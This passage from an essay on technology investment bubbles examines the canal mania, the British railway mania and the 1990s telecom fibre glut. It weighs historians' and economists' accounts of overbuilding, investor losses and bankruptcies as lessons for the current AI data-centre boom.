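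In *The Bubble Triangle*, the historians William Quinn and John Turner also accept that bubbles can encourage entrepreneurs and fund technologies that would get less money in an efficient market. They weigh those gains against the output lost when a bubble causes banks to fail, as the housing bubble of the 2000s did. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said, "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue." Thornhill quotes him in *AI's double bubble trouble* but thinks the AI boom is probably both a useful industrial bubble and a harmful financial one.

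### How often a bubble comes

All five of Perez's revolutions had a crash, but five cases are weak evidence that a crash always follows. If only three-quarters of major technologies led to a crash, there would still be a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that five picked at random all did. Perez instead chose revolutions that had already reshaped the economy, and she uses the crashes to date their turning points.

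Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business professors at the University of Maryland, wanted their sample to include technologies that had no bubble. For *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), they chose 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from research on long economic waves. They studied how each reached the market and what newspapers wrote about it, and rebuilt share-price records where none existed. They call a large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, and count it as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors were buying and a recognisable story about the technology was circulating.

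Some, but not all, of the 58 technologies had bubbles. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America went from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, and were down to $15 in 1932. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children without any speculation, and neither polyester nor the laser had a boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether the telephone had a bubble. Bell's shares doubled to $296 between October 1881 and March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884 and had recovered to between $200 and $230 by the end of the decade.

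Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch found that four conditions make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about who will profit, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology, a persuasive story, and inexperienced investors. Arc lighting shows how much the investors matter. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen who meant to keep their shares funded his company. London's stock exchange let small investors trade on two weeks' credit, and Brush's system became part of a bubble there in the spring of 1882.

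These conditions make a bubble more likely but not certain. Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss technologies for which their theory predicted a bubble that never occurred. Goldfarb's forecasts have had a mixed record. In a 2019 interview, Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, he said a bubble was forming in machine learning and that he thought Tesla was overvalued. Tesla's shares rose more than tenfold by the end of 2020.

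Alina Sorescu and colleagues tested the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in about 73% of cases (*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, 2018). INFORMS, the paper's publisher, presents this as good news for innovating companies, which may be able to raise equity on better terms while a bubble lasts (*A study of 175 years of stock market activity*, 2018).

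Booms that need physical infrastructure end in busts at a similar rate. In a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, William Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. These odds are the most relevant to AI because it already has both a boom and a physical build-out.

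Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, see AI as resembling the busts in two ways. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is funding construction. It differs in already having paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the annual cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the cost of those committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its present level.

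Share prices can collapse without an overbuild, so these rates do not show how often companies build too much.

### Objections to the theory

Some economists think the same rise and fall can happen without a frenzy. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006), start from the fact that uncertainty can make a company more valuable. If its profits are equally likely to grow by 20% a year or not at all, they will on average be almost 20 times as high after 20 years. If they grow steadily by 10% a year, they will be less than seven times as high.

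While a new technology is used only on a small scale, investors can spread its risk by holding other shares. Once the whole economy starts to adopt it, they no longer can, so they demand a higher return, and share prices fall even though the technology has succeeded. The pattern is visible afterwards, but nobody in the model can predict it.

Such a crash would give governments no reason to make the financial reforms that are central to Perez's remedy. Goldfarb and Kirsch answer that rational models do not explain why bubbles are more likely when novices are buying. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which account fits the dotcom boom.

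Perez's dates are another weakness. Her 2002 book treated the dotcom crash as the turning point, which fitted an installation period of about 30 years almost exactly. She later extended the turning point to include the 2008 financial crisis, but 55 years after the microprocessor the golden age has still not come. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who has been in touch with her since 2005, repeatedly asked when deployment would begin, and each time she replied that the necessary financial correction had not happened yet.

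Perez has given several reasons for the delay. In 2017 she said that the older generation has been slower to hand over power because people live longer. *Articles and Blogs*, the list of publications on her website, summarises a June 2022 post in which she mainly blames the rise of China and a global financial system detached from production. These explanations may be right, but a theory that allows for a 20-year delay is not much help in predicting when a crash will come.

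A revolution is just as hard to recognise while it is starting. In the same 2021 essay, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Thompson considered cryptocurrency the most obvious candidate for the next one.

In 1984, before Perez's book, Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued that long-wave theorists had not shown why major innovations should cluster at regular intervals, or why growth should rise and fall with them. Perez avoids part of this objection by writing about surges, in which a set of technologies spreads, instead of waves. She does not expect total output to move in step with these surges.

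Other economists reject Perez's view that only a cluster of technologies can drive a long upsurge. In their work on general-purpose technologies, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg treat electricity and semiconductors as engines of growth in their own right, and AI could be one too.

Her choice of cases also makes recovery look more certain than it is, because all five technologies succeeded. The writer Lü Peng drew the opposite lesson for robots in May 2026, warning that a technology that never becomes good enough will not recover after its bubble bursts. Investors lost interest in airships after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and no golden age followed.

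## The canal and railway booms

Canals and railways were the infrastructure of Perez's first two technological revolutions. Both eventually carried far more traffic than most sceptics thought possible, yet many of the people who paid for them lost money. This happened in England after the canal mania of the 1790s, in the United States around 1840, and in Britain again in the late 1840s.

### English canals in the 1790s

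The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal from his coal mines at Worsley to Manchester in 1761. A horse could pull about a ton on land but thirty tons or more by boat, according to Narron and Skeie's history of the episode for the New York Fed. The price of coal halved and the Duke's profits soared.

Early builders often had goods of their own to move. Textile merchants and coal owners built the Aire and Calder Navigation, which opened in 1700 and linked Leeds to the sea, to serve their own trade, according to the historian Mike Clarke's *The first canal age*. By the 1790s investors were buying canal shares for the dividends. Parliament authorised one new canal in 1790, with capital of £90,000, and twenty in 1793, with combined capital of £2.8 million. At a meeting in 1791 the promoters of the Rochdale Canal raised £53,000 at once and could have raised three times as much, according to the London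 Canal Museum's *What factors made the development of the canal network possible?* The full length of the canal did not open until 1804.

*The finance of canal building in eighteenth-century England* (Ward, 1974) traced the money mainly to landowners, merchants, manufacturers and tradesmen, many of whom lived near the route. They expected the coal trade to keep growing, and British coal output did rise, from 5.2 million tons in 1750 to 15 million in 1800 and 45 million in 1830.

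That growth did not reach every canal. A survey of 80 canal companies in 1825 put the average dividend at about 5.75% of original capital. The ten best companies averaged more than 27%, while 23 companies, with over a quarter of total capital, paid nothing. The best canals were mostly early ones that served coalfields and growing towns. Parliament authorised the Loughborough Canal in 1776, and by 1824 a year's dividend on one share would have supported a family, according to Global Financial Data's *The Loughborough Canal and the Greatest 70 Shares in History*.

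Many later canals ran through farming country, where loads were light and seasonal. Parliament authorised the Herefordshire and Gloucestershire Canal in 1791, but boats did not reach Hereford until 1845. The builders of the Dorset and Somerset Canal abandoned it during construction, and some canals that opened never made any money for their shareholders, according to Canal Junction's *History of canals in the UK, Canal Mania, decline and regeneration*.

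Dividends are an imperfect measure of these companies' earnings because early canal accounts were often unsound, as Arnold and McCartney (2011) point out in *‘Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition’*. Even so, a shareholder who received no dividends for thirty years had plainly made a bad investment.

### State canals in the United States

New York State opened the Erie Canal in 1825 and made a large profit from the tolls. Pennsylvania and Maryland feared that it would draw western trade away from Philadelphia and Baltimore, so they built their own canals. States further west borrowed for canals, railways and banks to attract settlers. By 1840 American states owed more than $170 million. They had borrowed much of it from European lenders, who could earn 6 or 7% on American bonds when bonds at home paid nearer 3%.

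Most of the states were relying on property taxes from rising land values to support these loans, and did not expect tolls to repay them quickly. If a canal raised the value of a state's farmland from $100 million to $200 million, a property tax of 0.6% would bring in another $600,000 a year, enough to pay 6% interest on $10 million of debt. Indiana approved $10 million of borrowing in 1836 for canals, roads and railways. It planned a Central Canal almost 300 miles long, but boats only ever used about eight miles of it, at Indianapolis.

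In 1841 and 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying their creditors. Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, in *Sovereign Default and Repudiation*, found that land sales and land values explain much of the timing of the defaults in the west and south. Historians had traditionally blamed the depression after the Panic of 1837, a banking crisis, for cutting canal revenue. Wallis and colleagues also found that the states kept borrowing to build after the panic and took on most of the defaulted debt then.

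Bondholders' losses depended on what each state could still tax. Maryland and Pennsylvania had waited too long to introduce a property tax, and they resumed payment, with back interest, as soon as they did. The other defaulting states already had high property taxes, as Grinath, Wallis and Sylla (1997) explain in *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*. Five of the nine defaulters repudiated some or all of their debts, though many of them were soon able to borrow again, according to *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints*. Among British holders of American bonds, the clergyman and wit Sydney Smith sold at a 40% loss, while the Wordsworth family held on, according to American Heritage's *Debts We Never Paid*.

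Illinois had stopped work on its canal between Lake Michigan and the Illinois River. Because an unfinished canal could earn nothing, some bondholders lent another $1.6 million to complete it, and it opened in 1848.

### Britain's railway mania

Private individuals provided almost all the money for British railways in the 1840s. A company needed an act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell, and promoters had to submit their plans each November for the next year's session. They made 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845, according to Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012).

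Investors could join a scheme by paying a 10% deposit. In return they received a certificate, known as scrip, which promised shares if Parliament approved the line. The company then demanded the rest in instalments, known as "calls", as construction progressed. Investors traded scrip freely, but the original subscriber remained liable for the calls.

This gave investors a highly leveraged bet. Suppose a £50 share required a £5 deposit. If investors valued the fully paid share at £55, the scrip was worth £10, so a 10% rise had doubled the holder's money. If they valued it at £40, the holder had lost the deposit and still owed £45 on the share.

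Railway investors committed to projects years before they had to pay for them in full. Parliament authorised £95 million of railway share capital in 1846, so subscribers who had paid deposits of £9.5 million owed the other £85.5 million over the next few years. Railway share prices peaked in August 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later, rising from £13.1 million in 1845 to £30.0 million in 1846 and £43.9 million in 1847, when the government's whole budget was about £50 million. These figures come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a history of the railway mania by a mathematician at the University of Minnesota.

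Companies kept building after they knew the returns would be poor. A line that costs £20,000 a mile, the usual estimate at the time, and earns a profit of £500 a mile each year returns 2.5%, so it isn't worth starting. But once the company has spent £15,000 a mile, the last £5,000 will earn 10%, so it makes sense to finish.

Parliament authorised almost 9,800 miles of new railway line from 1844 to 1848: 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846, 1,354 in 1847 and 371 in 1848. Companies extended the network from 2,044 miles at the end of 1843 to 7,336 miles in 1852, so they had built a little over half of what Parliament had approved. They finished some of the rest later and abandoned much of it.

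### More passengers, lower returns

Railway revenue rose every year of the bust. The table uses Odlyzko's figures for the whole industry, and the last column divides revenue by the capital invested.

| Year | Miles open | Capital invested | Revenue | Revenue per mile | Revenue as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5m | £6.1m | £2,499 | 6.9% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £167.3m | £8.4m | £2,129 | 5.0% |
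| 1849 | 6,032 | £234.4m | £11.4m | £1,890 | 4.9% |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £268.7m | £15.0m | £2,045 | 5.6% |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1m | £26.4m | £2,530 | 7.6% |

Between 1845 and 1849 railway revenue grew by 87%, but companies opened track and spent capital much faster. Revenue per mile did not pass its 1845 level again until 1856. The capital figures include lines still under construction, which were not yet earning revenue, so they make the late 1840s look a little worse than they were.

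Odlyzko attributes the investors' losses to several errors. Construction cost about 50% more than companies had projected, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took 50% of revenue instead of the expected 40%. Promoters typically forecast a 7% return, so a line planned to cost £100 would bring in £11.67 of revenue and £7 of profit. With these errors, it cost £150 and brought in £7.58 of revenue and £3.79 of profit, a return of 2.5%.

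Promoters could truthfully report that traffic was beating their forecasts. The writer Samuel Smiles, then secretary of a railway company, compiled figures for 13 lines in 1846 and showed that passenger numbers were 230% of the original estimates and goods tonnage 250%. Odlyzko found that revenue was only about on target. Passengers were making shorter journeys and paying lower fares than the forecasters had assumed. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that first-class traffic on the ten largest railways grew by 33% between 1843 and 1846, and third-class traffic by 187%.

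Companies also took traffic from one another. The promoters of a branch to Harrogate expected revenue of £20,000 a year. The York and North Midland Railway built it at four times the original estimate, and it earned £10,557 because three lines served the town by then. A committee of the company's shareholders later worked out what each part of the network was earning. Odlyzko and Campbell give similar returns for the lines that Parliament authorised before the mania (7.65% and 7.0%). They differ on the lines authorised in 1845 (4.15% and 0.6%), but both give returns below 0.1% for those authorised in 1846.

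In a 2009 book, the economist Mark Casson modelled a more efficient railway network and concluded that about 13,000 miles could have provided the same service as the 20,000 miles Britain had by 1914. Odlyzko, in a 2016 article, accepts that the network was wasteful but doubts that a central plan would have improved it, because planners in the 1840s would have shared most people's mistaken ideas about growth.

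Railway shares fell by 66% between August 1845 and April 1850 on Campbell and Turner's index. Dividends on established lines peaked at 7.3% of face value in July 1847 and fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Including dividends, investors in those lines earned about 7% in total over the eight years from 1843, while a group of large companies outside the industry returned 57%. Charlotte Brontë's £50 shares in the York and North Midland had once reached £120 but were worth £20 at the end of 1849. Investors who had lent to the companies or held preference shares mostly did well, because the companies had to pay them first.

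### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko argues that anyone with basic arithmetic could have seen the crash coming by the middle of 1846. Investors were on course to put between £200 million and £400 million into railways by about 1850, and many expected dividends of 10%. To pay those dividends, if running costs took a third of revenue, companies needed annual revenue equal to 15% of their capital, or £30–60 million, compared with the £6.1 million they earned in 1845.

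Britain did not have enough traffic to fill the gap. Railway companies hired "traffic takers", who forecast revenue from existing traffic on local roads and canals, and in the 1830s their forecasts had been accurate. They estimated passenger numbers by doubling the number of stagecoach passengers. Licence records implied that coaches in England and Wales carried people a total of 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that distance and charging two old pence a mile gives £6 million a year. Odlyzko uses the same figure after adding Scotland and excluding the roads that no railway would replace. In 1845 railways earned 56p from goods for every £1 from passengers, and at that ratio total revenue would be about £9.4 million.

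Railways took in £12.7 million in 1850, more than that estimate, but investors needed more than twice as much. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, they had learned the wrong lesson from the railway mania of the 1830s, which was wildly speculative but profitable. Shares crashed in 1837, but the investors who held on eventually did well. In the 1840s, many took that as a reason to ignore the sceptics.

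Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but rational, pricing near-term dividend growth well but missing what came after. For each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850, he compared the dividend yields of established railways with those of large companies in other industries. Railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he allowed for the dividend growth that railways achieved over the next two years, they looked overpriced in none, but when he allowed for six years of growth, they looked overpriced in 41.

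His test is limited because it uses the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, and because it covers only established lines, whereas the overbuild came largely from new ones. Campbell found that investors paid much less for new lines, relative to the capital behind them, than for lines already paying dividends, but even a much lower price is too high for a line that will earn 0.1%.

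Campbell argues that no one could have foreseen the failed harvest of 1845, the financial crisis of 1847 or the number of lines that Parliament would approve. But the harvest and the crisis cannot explain why returns stayed poor. Odlyzko's table lists 1850 as a year of prosperity, yet dividends were still low, and Campbell says dividends barely returned to their earlier level over the next two decades. He treats overexpansion as the more lasting cause.

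Much of the disagreement is therefore about dates. When share prices peaked in August 1845, Parliament had approved about 3,500 miles, and Odlyzko accepts that the arithmetic was less conclusive then. A year later it had approved another 4,538. Campbell's defence works well for investors who bought at the peak, but it is weak for anyone who was still confident after August 1846. Share prices fell slowly from the start of 1847 and reached the bottom in 1850.

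Pástor and Veronesi's theory does not fit well either. They argue that share prices fall because a successful technology becomes a risk to the whole economy. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) found little evidence for this in British share prices.

Campbell and Turner also question the idea that novices caused the mania. Using the subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, they found that women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, put up 1.2% of the capital. Merchants provided 30.7%, and gentlemen, officers and the nobility 34.3%. The top 4% of investors provided half the money. In the blog post *Who Invests during Bubbles?*, Turner (2012) goes further and describes the investors as neither naive nor irrational.

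The lists don't support quite so broad a conclusion. They name only the original subscribers, who could sell their scrip to anyone, and the 1846 list leaves out everyone who subscribed less than £2,000, so small investors near the peak are missing. In any case, experienced merchants can make the same mistake as novices. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill both invested, and Odlyzko thinks they had all the information they needed to see the problem.

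### What limited construction

No company in the 1840s could restrict the supply of railways as TSMC can restrict the supply of advanced chips. Labourers did almost all the work by hand, so contractors could expand by hiring. Odlyzko estimates that by 1847 the railway workforce was about twice the size of the British Army.

Parliament could have limited railway construction but chose not to. In 1844 the government set up a board under Lord Dalhousie to advise on which lines to approve. MPs often ignored its advice, and the government wound it up the next year. About a quarter of MPs had invested in railway shares. Landowners, who dominated Parliament, had learned that a railway raised the value of nearby land, so they could gain even from a line that ruined its shareholders. TSMC has a much stronger reason to be cautious about building than Parliament did, because it would own any fab that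 stood empty.

A shortage of money was a more effective limit. *The Economist* and other critics thought the country could afford £20–30 million of railway spending a year, while George Hudson, the most powerful railway promoter, put the figure at £70 million. Actual spending peaked between these estimates. As calls on railway shares came due, investors sold other shares to pay them, and companies postponed or cancelled lines. The shortage probably prevented a much larger overbuild, but it took effect only after investors had spent well over £100 million.

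Cost overruns were a poor warning of financial failure. Railways built in the 1830s typically cost twice what their engineers had estimated, yet many still paid good dividends. The same was true of canals. The Coventry Canal Company raised £50,000 to build 38 miles, ran out of money in 1771 and did not raise the rest until 1786, according to Forging Modernity. Its canal became one of the most profitable in England.

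The number of planned lines was a better signal, and it was public. On 17 November 1845 *The Times* published a list of 1,263 new railway projects, which together needed £563 million, more than Britain's GDP that year. They would have added about 30,000 miles to a network of about 2,400. Supporters replied that Parliament would reject most of them, much as Bernstein expects developers to build only about a third of the planned data centres. Parliament did reject most of them, but the 4,538 miles it approved in the next session, equal to about 15% of the mileage on the list, were still far too many.

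Critics had weakened their case by predicting disaster in 1844, when none came. They also asked mainly whether Britain could find the money and materials to build the railway lines, and hardly anyone considered how many passengers would use them. Discussion of AI has a similar bias when it concentrates on shortages of wafers and power.

### Historians on AI and the railways

For *Are bubbles good, actually?*, a Financial Times column, Harford (2025) asked William Quinn, John Turner and Andrew Odlyzko about the comparison with AI. Quinn was not persuaded that the railways show bubbles to be useful, because they left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. He was more hopeful about a crash, because the damage tends to be limited when banks stay out of the bubble, as they did in the 1840s.

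Krugman, like the BIS, sees more damage and thinks that falling railway investment pushed Britain into a recession. The economy also affected the railways, since a poor harvest and high interest rates had already hurt them before construction fell. Railway spending fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850, and the economy had recovered by 1850.

Debt made the American railway crash of 1873 much worse. Jay Cooke's bank failed that September after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and a long depression followed. Liaquat Ahamed, whose latest book is about that year, has said that the AI spending boom terrifies him (*I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, 2026). Quinn's point about banks becomes less reassuring as the AI build-out depends more on borrowing.

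Odlyzko doubts that railways are a good guide to AI. People in the 1840s understood how a railway worked and what it was for, he told Harford, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". Railways also met an urgent need, because coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine, even on good roads.

Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that the rest went mostly to consumers. The falling price of coal in Manchester is an early example, though the Duke of Bridgewater, whose canal had no competitor beside it, also profited greatly.

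The railway and AI booms have similar revenue targets. According to Odlyzko, railway investors needed revenue of roughly 5–10% of GDP within about five years, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI infrastructure needs about 9% of US GDP within six. British railways took until 1905 to reach 6%. Odlyzko argues that most of the extra railway revenue would have had to come from new economic activity, in a country whose economy was growing slowly. AI companies may reach their target faster, because they can sell worldwide over existing networks and compete for money that employers now spend on wages.

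## The telecom boom and the bust of 2000–2002

The companies that laid fibre-optic cable across the United States in the late 1990s had no reliable figure for internet traffic, and the usual estimate of its growth was more than ten times too high. Publicly traded telecom companies raised their annual capex from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002, according to *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a 2004 article by Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

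### New carriers and missing data

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996 to open local and long-distance telephone service to competition. AT&T had lost its monopoly in 1984, and MCI and Sprint already ran national networks, but the Act and excitement over the internet brought in many more companies. At the end of 1996, long-distance carriers had about 107,000 miles of fibre routes, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, a survey for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Qwest, which appeared in the survey's figures for the first time, had laid about 44 strands of fibre per mile of route, compared with AT&T's 32.

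According to Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, more than a dozen companies went on to build expensive networks. By early 2003 about 40 companies had internet backbones (the main long-distance links), many running side by side between the same cities.

Competition also made it harder to find out how much traffic there was. As a monopoly, AT&T had published its traffic and capacity to persuade regulators to approve its plans. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that once AT&T had rivals, every carrier kept those numbers secret. When the FCC asked carriers about their internet traffic in 1996, too few gave adequate answers for Kraushaar to publish a table.

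Global Crossing, which built the first transatlantic cable not owned by a consortium of established phone companies, forecast demand more accurately than most. Its plan assumed that demand would double every year, which was about right, but also that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals who expected much faster growth got all three and built competing cables. Global Crossing made matters worse by expanding into networks on land. Baker's argument about TSMC's wafers also depends on a supply bottleneck.

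Economists disagree about whether carriers built too many networks. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the route miles that each carrier owned from those it shared with other carriers through swaps and leases. Entry looked excessive when Hogendorn included the shared miles, but not when counting only the networks that companies had physically built. According to Channel Futures' *Identity Crisis*, the research firm KMI found that about 18% of the route length of 39 carriers in 1999 was dark fibre (laid but carrying no traffic) that they held under long-term contracts with other firms. This suggests how much of the route length was counted more than once.

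Route miles don't measure how much fibre carriers put in each trench, so a moderate number of routes could still hold far too much fibre. Between 1997 and 2000, US deployment of backbone fibre rose fivefold, while total fibre deployment rose by half, according to a Telecommunications Industry Association study covered in Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002).

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

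Internet traffic did double about every 100 days for about two years. Web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in ordinary households, and traffic on US backbones rose roughly a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996 before going back to doubling about once a year. Coffman and Odlyzko, who both worked at AT&T's research laboratory at the time, estimated these volumes in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996.

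| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was unlikely to be doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko started from the traffic that one well-measured backbone carried at the end of 1994 and applied that growth rate. At that rate, every American internet user would have been receiving 5 megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000, about 90 times what a dial-up modem could handle.

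The claim came from UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. In 1997 a white paper from the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, as saying that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in April 1998, citing Inktomi. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted fibre capacity as traffic, so building more fibre looked like growing demand. WorldCom denied intending to mislead and said the number referred to capacity.

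Odlyzko reviewed the record in *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a post to a mailing list for network engineers. At the end of 2000, O'Dell had written in an email that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, a network that starts full is a quarter full after one year and one-sixteenth full after two.

Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. *off-topic* (Young, 2010), from the same mailing-list discussion, reproduces Odlyzko's summary of why they kept quiet. Some did not want to criticise colleagues in front of outsiders. Genuity, an internet provider, worried that reporting slower growth would make it look as if it was losing customers to rivals. The claim was also useful inside companies, because nobody examined expansion plans too closely when they believed traffic was exploding.

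AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the division's staff and convinced them that it was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising fast. Many of the staff seemed disappointed, partly because believing they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

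Others believed the claim because it matched what they saw. One engineer's business, for example, had grown a thousandfold in two years. Traffic growth slowed in 1997, partly because suppliers could not deliver equipment and connections quickly enough. Carriers then expanded capacity very fast in 1997 and 1998 to catch up, and people who watched the construction could easily mistake it for a new surge in traffic.

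Many investors also believed that customers would fill any capacity that carriers built. Jack Grubman, a prominent telecom analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Coffman and Odlyzko tested this idea on the transatlantic link of JANET, the British academic network, which doubled in capacity in May 1998. JANET announced that afternoon use had already passed 80 of the link's 90 megabits a second, but its daily records showed that traffic had risen by less than a third and that weekday use had fallen from about 58% of capacity to about 35%.

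The industry association estimated that a new long-distance link could take two years if the carrier had to obtain rights of way and dig. Suppose a carrier orders enough capacity for traffic that doubles every 100 days, about 12.5-fold growth a year, but traffic only doubles each year. By the earlier lead-time formula, customers will use 2.5% of the capacity when the link opens.

### More capacity from the same fibre

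Carriers were also increasing the capacity of the fibre they already had. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends many signals down one strand, each on its own wavelength of light, and equipment at the far end separates them. Optical amplifiers along the route can strengthen all the wavelengths together. A carrier with suitable fibre can therefore add capacity by installing electronics at the ends of the line, without digging another trench.

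In the mid-1990s a strand of fibre on the busiest routes carried 2.5 gigabits a second. The first WDM systems went on sale in 1996, and Ciena's put 16 channels of 2.5 gigabits each on a strand, for a total of 40 gigabits a second. In 1998 Lucent promised a system with 40 channels of 10 gigabits each, or 400 gigabits a second. By early 2003 a strand could carry 80 such channels, or 800 gigabits a second, more than 300 times as much as in the mid-1990s.

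If the amount of fibre grows fivefold and each strand can carry ten times as much, potential capacity grows fiftyfold. Traffic grew eight- or ninefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2000. Total traffic on US internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits a second in late 2002, less than half of what one fully equipped strand could carry, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). In practice, one strand could not have carried it all, because the traffic was going to different cities.

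WDM added to supply and also reduced the value of older networks. In 2002 the owners of TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, switched it off after 14 years. It could carry 560 megabits a second in total, and one wavelength on a newer cable carried 18 times as much.

The supply of computing can jump in a similar way, even with a limit on new chips, if better software lets existing GPUs do several times as much work.

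### Bonds, supplier loans and swaps

Start-up carriers had little revenue, so they borrowed. Telecom companies worldwide raised about $415 billion in bonds and $890 billion in bank loans between 1996 and 2001, according to the Financial Times in September 2001. Those totals include established phone companies and European mobile operators, many of which were borrowing to buy radio licences. The new American carriers relied heavily on high-yield, or "junk", bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Level 3, founded to build a national fibre network, sold $2 billion of them in a single issue in 1998. At an industry forum in March 2001, the analyst John Dexheimer estimated that about $250 billion of the loans for new fibre were dubious.

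Equipment makers lent to their customers too. By the end of 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customers in loans and guarantees, and Nortel about $3 billion. A supplier that lends a customer $100 million to buy its equipment reports $100 million of sales straight away. If the customer fails before repaying the loan, the supplier may not recover the money. Critics now compare these loans with Nvidia's investments in its own customers. Cisco's sales figures were also misleading, because buyers had ordered more than they needed.

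Lucent's largest loan was to Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings by radio. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. A court later ordered Lucent to return another $188 million, which Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed.

Carriers also used swaps to increase their reported revenue. Suppose two carriers sell each other 20-year rights to use network capacity, each for $100 million. The payments cancel out, but each carrier reports $100 million of revenue immediately and treats its own purchase as capex, which it writes off at $5 million a year. Both show a first-year profit of $95 million from a deal that brought in no cash. Qwest later reversed about $950 million of revenue from such swaps in 2000 and 2001.

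Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts these heavily indebted newcomers with the profitable companies that are paying for much of the AI build-out. But WorldCom, an established carrier with millions of customers, was also part of the telecom boom, and its stock-market value reached $168 billion in 1999.

### Falling prices and bankruptcies

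Dreazen reported that the glut cut bandwidth prices by an average of 65% a year in 2001 and 2002. Traffic was still close to doubling each year, but a carrier that sells twice as much at 35% of the old price loses 30% of its revenue.

Because carriers had borrowed heavily, falling prices could bankrupt them even as traffic grew. A hypothetical carrier that borrowed $1 billion at 10% and brings in $200 million a year can pay its $100 million of interest and $50 million of running costs. If its traffic doubled and its prices fell 65% each year, its revenue would be $140 million after one year, too little to cover both. After two years, its traffic would have quadrupled, but its revenue would be $98 million, less than the interest alone.

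Traffic growth was also slowing by then. One analyst put it at 85% in the US in 2002, and Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer then at WorldCom, thought it might be as low as 40% in 2003.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its executives had committed about $11 billion of accounting fraud, partly by recording running costs as capital spending. The carriers 360networks, XO, e.spire, Velocita and McLeod also failed. Optical-equipment makers suffered with their customers, and $1,000 of Nortel shares in September 2000 was worth $72 a year later.

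Creditors' recoveries varied widely. Most WorldCom bondholders received new bonds and shares worth about 36 cents for each dollar of their claims. Under the deal Global Crossing reached in August 2002, its creditors were to receive between five and six cents for each dollar of debt. They were to share $300 million in cash, $200 million in new notes and 38.5% of the reorganised company, a stake worth about $157 million at the price new investors agreed to pay. WorldCom still had a large telephone business, while Global Crossing mainly had capacity to sell in a glutted market.

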